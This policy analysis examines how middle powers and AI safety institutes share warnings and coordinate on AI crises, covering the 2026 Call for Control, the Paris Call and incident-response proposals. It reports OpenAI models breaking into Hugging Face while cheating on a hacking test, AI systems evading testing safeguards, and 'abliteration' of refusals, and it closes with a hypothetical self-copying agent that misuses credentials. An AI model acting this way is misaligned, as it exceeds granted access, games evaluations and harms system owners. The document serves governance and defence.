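The NSA and two other American agencies gave the first public warning on 2 December. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the new American post-quantum standards.

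The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not say when the NCSC had heard. He could vouch for the discovery a day after the American announcement, which suggests, though not conclusively, that the agency had known for longer. The prime minister's office also backed the NSA's assessment (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

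Britain's statement was useful to governments that had only public information. On 30 November, Anthropic had published an unrelated attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum methods. When the American warning followed two days later, even specialists struggled to tell how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). An official who thought the warning was about lattices might have delayed the move to post-quantum methods, when the right response was to speed it up. Whitehouse made clear that the new discovery concerned different algorithms, which were already in use.

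The companies had been more open about findings that posed less danger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks in detail because neither affected systems in use. The company showed its November lattice results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. The public got only a general warning about the weaknesses in current encryption. This pattern is reasonable because other governments could act on the warning without knowing the method.

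The delay still mattered because, according to the NSA, hostile states are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they have the means. Foreign ministries got general advice in December, along with everyone else. A ministry that had heard in the summer could have moved its most sensitive traffic to safer methods several months sooner. It might also have wanted to know which algorithms were weak, so that it could replace those first.

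### Did the Network carry any of this?

No public account of either case describes the Network passing on information. In the documented exchanges, companies informed governments, the NSA informed its British partner, and government agencies informed the public. The table below separates what is on record from what may have happened privately.

| Question | On record | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who had private information about Mythos in April? | US agencies, UK AISI and the Glasswing partners | Whether UK AISI told other institutes anything before it published |
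| What did finance officials hear? | Anthropic planned to brief them | The content of any briefing |
| Who knew about the encryption weaknesses before 2 December? | The NSA and CAISI | When Britain heard, and whether any other government did |
| Did the Network discuss either case? | No published account says so | Any private calls between institutes, or talks at the July meeting in Seoul |

The Network's members probably discussed Mythos privately, since they met in Seoul three months after its release and the British had run the most prominent cyber test of the year. But the EU's experience suggests that any such exchange did not meet members' needs. The EU AI Office and UK AISI both belong to the Network, and UK AISI had tested Mythos by April. Yet in late May, Commission officials were still planning a trip to San Francisco to find out what the model could do. This is weak evidence, since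 they also wanted access to the model, which only Anthropic could give.

The encryption case is a clearer example of information reaching one member of the Network and apparently stopping there. VandeHei reports that the companies directly told CAISI, the American member. The discovery then stayed secret for months, which would have been harder if CAISI had told nine other institutes. CAISI may also have had no authority to tell them, because the matter involved national security and the NSA was handling it. Britain learned of the discovery when an intelligence partner told its cybersecurity agency, and there is no sign that UK AISI was involved.

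Two more members, Australia and Canada, may have had an advantage because they belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain and New Zealand. In June the alliance issued a joint warning that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Australian and Canadian officials may therefore also have heard about the encryption weaknesses early, but the public reports name only Britain. France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea are outside the alliance, although some have their own intelligence links with the United States.

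The Network may have helped less directly by teaching its members how to interpret the British results. Australia and the EU AI Office had worked with Britain on the 2025 hacking tests, so their officials were well placed to understand what they could conclude from three successes in ten attempts. That experience could help them judge a finding once it was public, but not learn about an unreleased model.

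## Have governments begun to turn technical exchange into political coordination?

In the autumn of 2026, presidents and prime ministers took up AI risks, which they had mostly left to their AI safety institutes. On 21 September, leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. On 9 November, France hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which nine governments and several leading AI companies have signed. The signatories of both texts ask for shared reporting of serious incidents, and the Paris Call names the Network. So far governments have produced statements and plans, but none has publicly given the Network new authority.

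### From Davos to Évian

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did much to popularise the idea of a middle-power coalition. In a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he urged countries to form coalitions issue by issue, with partners who agree on enough to act together. Others soon applied this to AI. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that Britain and Canada should pool expertise, resources and standards so that they don't have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. But the paper is mostly about using AI, and less about its risks.

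In April the British technology secretary promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. Going by the published lists, the four countries have not yet all signed the same statement. Canada and Germany signed the September statement at its launch, and Canada, France and Britain signed the November statement.

By June some AI policy specialists were getting impatient. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in the British High Commission in Ottawa, where the reporter could quote speakers but not name them. One adviser said that Carney's speech had led to little meaningful follow-up. Participants suggested that middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, could create an authority over AI companies that was separate from the United States and China. One speaker who had just visited California said that staff at frontier companies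 did not trust the American government to act in good faith and so wanted middle powers to step in. This account is anonymous and second-hand, so it is hard to know how many of the staff think so.

In the same week, G7 leaders met AI executives at a summit in Évian, France. Days earlier, the US government had cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, which SecurityWeek reported overshadowed the discussion. French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American officials' recognition of the danger, but criticised the order as nationalist and urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an "international forum" where countries could draw up rules. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more concerned with access, arguing that Europe and the United States had a "mutual interest" in letting their citizens and companies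 use the best models safely, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026).

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind wanted an American-led coalition, and BetaKit says Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. Three months later, he was backing a statement that the United States had not signed.

That summer, the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). This gave a voice to the many countries outside the Network, but so many governments are unlikely to agree on anything quickly.

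### Text messages between leaders

In September, several heads of AI companies said development was moving too fast. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that if three heads of arms companies had warned they were losing control of their products, governments would have intervened. Støre was already in close contact with colleagues abroad, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

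Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, that Støre texted Carney to ask him to join a plan for regulating AI. Støre said the answer came within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." At about the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Macron's government was also asking the UN Security Council to take up AI and security, and the Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September.

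A prime minister can quickly commit a country, which the head of an AI safety institute cannot do. But contacts between leaders depend on who is in office. Macron's second term ends in May 2027, and the next French president may be less interested.

The leaders and their aides told the newspaper that they saw the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was lifting its stock market and economic growth. Zeff and colleagues compare the leaders' effort to the nuclear arms treaties of the early atomic age. Unlike those treaties, which included the states that had the weapons, this effort does not include the two countries with most of the frontier developers.

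Carney's own proposal, according to the same article, is a worldwide body for "technology stability" that would help write rules and limits for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board is not based on a treaty either, and relies on national authorities to put its standards into law. If Carney has something similar in mind, the new body would face the same problem as the AI institutes, because few national authorities have legal power over AI developers. The proposal, as reported, does not specify who would belong, who would pay or what the body could require.

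### What the Call for Control asks for

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. They open by observing that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They cite no source, but the description closely matches the incidents that UK AISI had reported in July.

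The leaders' first demand is that companies develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks. This is an odd demand to make of companies, which can test their own models but cannot make testing mandatory. Only a legislature or regulator can do that, and the signatories did not promise to do so.

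The second demand, the closest to the Network's existing work, is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and become more transparent, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". The leaders also want countries in every region to have scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. The Call puts incident monitoring, which the institutes had left out of their mission statement, back on the agenda of heads of government, but does not define a serious incident.

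Finally, the leaders ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. One threshold might be the ability to attack a well-defended computer network without human help. Governments would first have to agree on the thresholds, and the Network's members have published no common limit on dangerous abilities.

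One news summary overstated the power this institution would have. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, includes an agency fact box describing a body that could summon states that cross the limits. In the original text, the body convenes states *when* a threshold is crossed. That could mean an emergency meeting, and the state where the model was built need not have broken any rule.

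The Call also does not ask anyone to slow down, although Støre came close to doing so. In a Finnish-language press release from the President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Støre says that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The leaders may have left this out to get more signatures, or because they could not enforce it.

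NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes. He partly conceded the point, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political tool it had, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research.

### Who signed the Call

Early reports differ on how many countries signed the Call. The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because both Finland's president and prime minister signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined by then,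 since the Call remains open for endorsement, or the higher number may be a miscount.

France was not on the list of signatories when the Call for Control launched. The Wall Street Journal article could give the impression that it was, because it includes Macron in the same group of leaders. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called France's absence particularly visible but warned readers not to take it for opposition. Seven weeks later, the Paris Call, hosted by France, cited the Call for Control as part of the groundwork for cooperation. Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, China and the United States had not signed by 23 September either.

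Of the Call's twenty countries, only Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore are members of the Network in their own right. Norway, which helped lead the effort, is not a member, and Finland takes part only through the EU.

### What the Paris Call promises

Macron hosted the November meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that around fifty people joined the discussions, including Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign.

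The participants made three broad commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and early warning, in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Some of the promises are much firmer than others.

| Subject | Who promises | How firm the wording is |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test findings | All signatories | They "agree to publish" the non-sensitive ones |
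| Outside evaluation of models | Developers | They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Ways to shut models down | Developers | They "commit to implement" them, for operations within their control |
| Rapid alert systems | All signatories | Deployment "is essential", with no date or operator |
| A new cooperation mechanism | All signatories | They see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
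| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | They "commit to offer" them |

The first commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control over AI. The signatories recognise the role that networks such as NAAIMES "can play" in making methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. This recognition is useful but gives the Network no task, deadline or budget. The framework would also take the members into subjects they have so far avoided in public, since none of their published joint tests covered weapons or loss of control.

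The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository "could encompass" protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. A ministry in Sierra Leone, which signed but has no seat in the Network, could then compare results from several countries without asking each of them.

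Setting up the repository would involve two questions that the Network's members had not settled in February: how flexible a reporting template should be, and what to hold back. A strict template makes results easier to compare, but may leave out the settings that explain why two institutes got different scores. The signatories did not say who decides which findings are sensitive, so a developer or government could withhold almost anything about a dangerous ability. They also did not name anyone to run the repository.

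The second commitment, on responsibility, contains the strongest language in the text. The signatories promise to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Where a country's authorities have done neither, there is no standard to comply with. But the option of recognising a standard could help smaller countries. Norway, for instance, could adopt the Network's testing guidance instead of writing its own.

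Governments also acknowledge that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Support for outside evaluation is more qualified than the table shows, because it must also be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now lets only the British and American institutes test its unreleased models could probably continue to do so.

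The shutdown promise is more specific. It covers training and internal use as well as public products. This matters because some of the worst risks may arise inside a company long before release, as Apollo Research has argued. The promise cannot cover copies of a model that other people have already downloaded. For these open-weight models, developers only acknowledge the risk that someone will remove the safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which strips out a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

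The third commitment, on early warning, is the most relevant to governments that learned about Mythos from the news. The signatories see rapid alert systems as essential for preventing a chain of failures. They want companies and governments to share information, both among themselves and with each other, about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and "precursor signals" of serious harm.

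The opening sentence commits all signatories to such systems, but the details that follow are weaker. The signatories recognise "the value of" strengthening existing reporting arrangements and agreeing on how to classify incidents, while any new mechanism is only to be explored. The text does not require anyone to send a warning or specify who would receive one.

### Nine governments and an unsettled list of companies

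Official pages also give different lists of signatories to the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. It includes a note that the statement "is being updated". The Dutch page, from the following day, lists the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine is therefore the better count, though more governments may have joined since, because the statement remains open.

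The full list of companies is uncertain because the Canadian and Dutch pages differ. Both include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Canada's page also includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company, which the Dutch page omits without explanation. Canada lists four civil-society supporters too, including LawZero, the AI safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November.

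The texts differ by one word. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. Canada's does not, probably because it is an earlier draft. Verification means checking that others have done what they promised. Including it makes the text somewhat more ambitious, but the signatories did not explain how they would carry out these checks.

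The table shows which of the Network's members had signed each statement, according to the September launch list and the Dutch list of 10 November.

| Network member | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | Yes, through the Commission's president | No |
| France | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
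| South Korea | No | No |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Eight of the ten signed at least one of the statements, but only Canada signed both. Each absence is weak evidence of a government's position, since the government may have lacked time to approve the text or may have signed later. Still, the political coalition and the technical network are clearly different groups. Neither the Commission, the only member institution with strong legal powers over developers, nor South Korea, which hosted the Network's latest meeting, is on the Paris list.

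### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the Paris Call for lacking enforcement power. The signatories set no deadlines, penalties or shared limits on risk, and appointed nobody to check whether governments and companies keep their commitments.

Macron said the meeting had won commitments "from all" on three priorities: better independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, and more responsibility for developers. He exaggerated, because the United States took part but did not sign. But he persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft to sign the same text as nine governments, and a government can now cite it when asking one of those companies for information. The companies would find the shutdown promise especially awkward to disown.

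The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December soon tested the promise of early warning. If VandeHei's account is right, both companies were already discussing this work with the Trump administration when they signed in Paris. Such weaknesses fit any reasonable definition of a precursor signal, yet Britain is the only signatory government known to have received private information about them.

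On the public evidence, CeSIA's criticism is fair. Canada, France, Japan and Norway had joined the companies in a promise of early warning, and there is no public sign that they received any warning as a result. The companies did not break the Paris Call, which asks them only to recognise the value of sharing such information. They may also have had good reasons for secrecy, since a leak could have helped attackers before anyone had moved to safer methods.

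### Should Britain or Canada lead?

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate on AI and that Britain should help them do so. Britain is well placed to help because it coordinates the Network, and its institute has the most staff and has often tested frontier models early.

Britain will also hold the G20 presidency in 2027. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to use it to broker a global AI agreement, Stanciuc reported. After the Paris meeting, the British government still planned to take international AI norms to the G20, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Doing so would bring the United States and China into the discussion, along with large middle powers such as Brazil and India. But the G20 works by consensus, so either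 superpower could block an agreement or weaken it. Norway, Kenya and Singapore are not members and would need an invitation, while Finland would have to rely on the EU's seat.

There are other reasons to doubt a British lead. Britain was absent from the September list and from the first Paris list. Its closeness to the United States is also a drawback for the countries it wants to lead because, as in the encryption case, Britain may often know things they don't and be unable to tell them.

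Canada has the better record on the two statements, since it signed both at their launch. Carney has proposed a new international body, and Bengio, who oversees the International AI Safety Report, is Canadian. But Canada's institute played a smaller part than Britain's in the Network's joint tests, and one adviser at the Ottawa meeting said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

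A division of labour looks more practical than a single leader. Britain could do most of the technical work and provide a place on the G20's agenda, while Canada, Finland and Norway gather political support. RUSI's proposal for joint British and Canadian leadership is similar, but it concerns using AI more than controlling it. Finland and Norway have shown that a country without its own seat in the Network can organise a large group of governments, at least for a two-page text.

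### What had followed by December

The clearest follow-up is an agreement between two of the Paris signatories. On 12 November, the British and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Oslo. They committed to explore closer cooperation between UK AISI and AI Norway, a Norwegian government body. The two bodies would share good practice in AI security and testing, as well as knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems. The countries' cybersecurity agencies would also be involved.

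Norway could learn a good deal from this without joining the Network. The ministers named the offices that would do the work, which the Paris Call mostly did not do, and agreed to stay in regular contact. But the statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and cooperation depends on each country's laws, policies and resources. If a developer or the US government has told UK AISI something in confidence, Norway still has no right to hear it.

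*Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported in October that Norway has also been working on a national strategy for AI safety. The strategy could eventually settle which Norwegian office receives a warning from abroad and who acts on it.

The larger plans had made less visible progress. By early December, it was hard to find any announcement of who would run the shared repository, which incidents would trigger an alert or when the signatories would next meet. Less than a month had passed since Paris, so it is too early to call this a failure. The repository would be a good early test, because the Network's members have already published guidance, software and test results that could go in it.

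## How could a network of middle powers respond to an AI crisis?

The signatories of the Paris Call want alert systems but named nobody to run them. Five months earlier, Chatham House had suggested building on the existing network of AI safety institutes. The institutes' technical staff know one another, which would help in an emergency, though their governments would still have to make the hard decisions. To respond within hours, the institutes would also need people on duty at night, a secure way to exchange evidence and legal permission to share it.

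### Chatham House's proposal

Chatham House's proposal of 3 June 2026 described two options for middle powers. They could coordinate with one another, or a country could align itself with the United States or China, offering AI companies there public data, energy or special treatment in return for access to their models. Chatham House accepts that alignment can bring some security, but warns that it doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The American order against foreign users, nine days after the proposal, confirmed this warning.

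Under the plan for coordination, the Network would share information about threats and support rapid response teams that work across borders. Governments and companies would form groups to share information about risks, as the cybersecurity industry already does. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain would host backchannels, which are private lines of communication for use when official talks stall.

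The proposal is short and does not cover who would staff the teams or pay for them. A longer Chatham House paper that March, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), had given more detail. It bases the teams on the medical teams that the World Health Organization (WHO) convenes during outbreaks and the computer incident response teams that many countries have. An AI team would diagnose the threat, try to stop it getting worse and help governments respond together.

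Wilkinson and colleagues consider the Network the most viable host for such teams because its members have tested models together and some have agreements with developers. But they would start with allies that already share intelligence, for example through the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes, which would be quicker than getting ten governments to agree. This would also leave some members out. Kenya, for example, belongs to none of those three groups.

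They also want governments to give the institutes a formal, funded role in crises and decide in advance what would trigger emergency powers. Drafting agreements before a crisis could also save time. Negotiators had a complete text for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted it as the Kigali Amendment in 2016. An AI equivalent could be a two-page agreement on what governments will tell one another in the first 24 hours of a crisis. Ministers who would not sign it today might sign it during an emergency.

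The public-private groups could model themselves on cybersecurity's Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which collect reports from companies and governments and pass on the lessons without naming the source. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a private meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, recommends similar bodies for AI. An industry alliance has since drafted rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, whose members would report incidents within four business days, according to the trade publication Channel Dive. That deadline is short enough for members to learn from an incident, but too long to help stop an AI agent that is still spreading.

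Middle powers would have some bargaining power in these groups. According to Chatham House, they and AI companies both want to keep customers' trust and avoid a failure that spreads through many systems at once. A bloc of countries that buys a lot of AI could ask its suppliers for an emergency telephone number as part of the deal.

Backchannels are harder to judge because they matter most between the United States and China. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says the two countries have hotlines but none specifically for AI incidents, and recommends a channel that would quickly put technically capable people in touch. A middle power could host one, or carry messages if the two governments would not speak directly, though each relay would add delay. Beijing would probably trust Switzerland or Singapore more than Britain, which is an American intelligence partner. Switzerland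 is not in the Network, so a channel there would need its own link to the institutes.

### Lessons from WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 shows what such a network would have to handle. WannaCry was malicious software that locked files and demanded payment, and it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It affected over a third of National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England and cost the NHS £92 million, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. An independent researcher stopped it the evening it began by buying a web address that worked as an off switch.

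The 2017 WannaCry attack exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed the update. Some NHS trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An alert would therefore do little good unless the government agency that receives it passes it on to hospitals, ports and banks, with instructions their staff can follow even on a weekend.

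Companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the early response to WannaCry, and much of the information passed through informal contacts. This supports Chatham House's view that a loose network can be useful in a crisis. But Wilkinson and colleagues also found that the attack led to few new international arrangements, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready.

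NotPetya followed in June and did even more damage. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then moved through companies' internal networks, partly with stolen passwords, so it could reach even computers that had the latest security updates. Nobody found an off switch that worked worldwide. AI agents could be harder still to stop if they try another method when one fails. But many agents depend on a model that runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut them off. The developer can't do this if an agent uses an open-weight model.

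### A working network and a binding duty

The EU already has a system for cyberattacks that does much of what Chatham House wants for AI. Its CSIRTs Network connects national computer security incident response teams, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides the secretariat. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, an organisation in an important sector must send its national team or authority an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. If the incident affects other member states, the national authorities must inform them and ENISA without undue delay.

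A separate group, EU-CyCLONe, brings together the officials who manage large cyber crises and links the technical teams to political leaders. Technicians can therefore exchange evidence without deciding what a government should do, and they know whom to call when someone must decide. The AI institutes have a counterpart to the technical group but not to EU-CyCLONe. They also have no shared law on when to inform one another. The EU was able to create one because its members already make laws together.

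The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, go further. Each government must have a contact office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When a government judges that an outbreak may be an international emergency, it must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A single case of smallpox or SARS requires notification. The AI Network's members have no such duty.

A duty to notify does not guarantee a joint response, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the WHO could not enforce its advice, and governments chose very different policies and competed for vaccines. Still, a government with an early warning can protect its own people even if others do nothing. The duty to notify is probably the most valuable part of the health regulations for middle powers, and it would not require them to agree on a common response.

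### Six steps, and who could take them

Any response involves roughly six steps. The members of the AI Network have published no duty roster, severity scale or plan for emergencies. They may have private arrangements, but the table is written as if they have none.

| Step | Who could do it today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The organisation under attack, the model's developer, cyber agencies | A way to connect the victim's evidence with the developer's |
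| Classify | Each institute or agency, by its own criteria | Agreed severity levels |
| Notify | Developers to their regulators; cyber agencies to their partners | Contacts on duty day and night, secure channels, legal permission to share |
| Assess jointly | Institutes that have run joint tests | Rapid access to logs and to the model |
| Decide | Ministers, regulators and company executives | Triggers set in advance, and a named person in charge |
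| Act | Developers, cloud companies, operators of the affected systems | Authority to order a shutdown, and plans that fit together |

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the problem with detection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI agent system broke into the company, which hosts AI models and data for others. The agents stole passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion but did not know whose agents they were. Five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI revealed that two of its own models had carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a hacking test (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

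Hugging Face had evidence of the attack, while OpenAI had the records that explained it. A network of governments could have put this information together sooner only if both companies had reported to it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's agent incidents, treats the episode as a failure to coordinate between organisations as well as to control the agents. Its proposed remedies include a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence and agreed terms for giving outsiders access to that record.

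Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A rapid response team would need a capable model ready beforehand, or a developer's promise to lift the blocks.

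To classify an incident, a network could start with the eight questions in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which include whether AI caused the incident, how severe the harm is and whether containing it requires other countries. Depending on the answers, officials escalate the incident for international coordination, send an alert so that others can prepare, or take no international action. The paper calls for escalation even before anyone has been harmed if a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, a model's weights are stolen, or a developer loses control of a model.

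Gomez and colleagues tested their framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Because they applied the framework themselves, on paper, the test does not show that tired officials would agree during a real crisis. The framework would be especially useful to a network because it lets officials assess incidents with the same cause as a group, so that minor break-ins in three countries count as one serious event.

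Agreeing on severity levels should be one of the easier tasks. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues consulted experts and found that incident reporting and shared risk categories were among the most feasible kinds of cooperation, because they don't require anyone to disclose sensitive technical details. Nuclear regulators already have a standard scale for accidents, which avoids arguments about terms during an emergency.

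An article on the website Just Security proposes a standing rapid response network of AI safety institutes, including China's, with binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours. The institutes could not make these commitments themselves, because they can act only within their national mandates. Governments could start by authorising their institutes to share a short list of facts about each incident, such as when it happened, what kind of system it affected and what operators should look for.

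The institutes have most to offer in joint assessment, because they have spent two years comparing logs and tracing why their results differed, but those exercises took months. At a UN meeting in July, a Singaporean cybersecurity official said that attackers who once took weeks to exploit a flaw may now do so within days or even hours, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*. Another speaker described how about 200 corporate security chiefs worked on a joint briefing over a weekend after the release of Mythos, which shows that experts without a mandate can work fast when someone convenes them.

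The institutes are less suited to making decisions. The Future Society warns that giving them enforcement powers could spoil their relations with companies that let them test models voluntarily. It would be safer for the institutes to advise and a regulator or minister to give orders. Chatham House's idea of giving them a formal crisis role is compatible with this if the role is to give advice quickly, not to police companies.

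### What companies plan to do when prevention fails

Companies would carry out many of the most important actions, such as suspending a model or blocking an account. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about working with others afterwards. The policies often specify which test results would make a company add safeguards or delay a release, but they do not specify who should contact whom if a model has copied itself to servers in another country.

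Mengesha argues that better coordination helps everyone, but the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Companies also like to keep their options open. As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for the same set of imagined crises. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

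Comparing companies' crisis plans could reveal that a cloud company intends to wait for the developer's confirmation before it disconnects a dangerous agent, while the developer intends to wait for the cloud company's logs. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they would leave the agent running. Mengesha suggests making a company's eligibility for government contracts depend on the quality of its plan. Middle powers could do this without a treaty, because they are large customers.

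Countries also need to practise their plans. The Future Society points out that aviation and the nuclear industry must rehearse for emergencies, while many organisations have never tested their AI response plans. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether they run exercises with AI scenarios, have emergency plans that cover AI, and have clear arrangements between agencies. Even neighbours with difficult relations can rehearse together. According to *The Crowd in the Machine*, Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers once simulated a joint response to an earthquake and developed a shared procedure. The institutes could hold similar exercises for AI before anyone gives them new powers.

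### A hypothetical weekend

In a hypothetical scenario, a company in Singapore sells scheduling software to ports and uses an AI agent to maintain it. The agent is a small program that sends requests to a model on an American developer's servers. It can spread by copying the program, while the model stays where it is. At 6 pm London time on a Friday in February 2027 (2 am on Saturday in Singapore), the agent runs into an obstacle while installing an update. It finds a password with far too much access and uses it to get into customers' systems.

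| Hour | What happens | Likely response today | Response with preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts copying itself to customers' servers | None | None |
| 5 | A French port notices strange traffic at midnight | The port reports a break-in to the French cyber agency | The agency also sends a short alert to its foreign counterparts |
| 9 | The Singaporean company finds the agent's logs and stops its own copy, but the others keep running | The company tells Singapore's cyber agency | Singapore classifies the case as loss of control across borders and wakes the other members' duty officers |
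| 10 | The agent reaches ports in Kenya and Canada | Neither country knows | Both countries tell their ports to cancel the password; Singapore calls the developer |
| 12 | The developer's staff in San Francisco notice unusual use of the model | They block the accounts they recognise | They blocked the accounts an hour ago, using Singapore's list |
| 16 | The agent changes settings that it thinks are blocking the update | Cranes stop in Mombasa and Halifax | A few systems fail, but most ports have already locked the agent out |
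| 24 | Surviving copies look for new passwords | Four countries each investigate part of the problem | The institutes compare logs and test how the agent reacts to being blocked |

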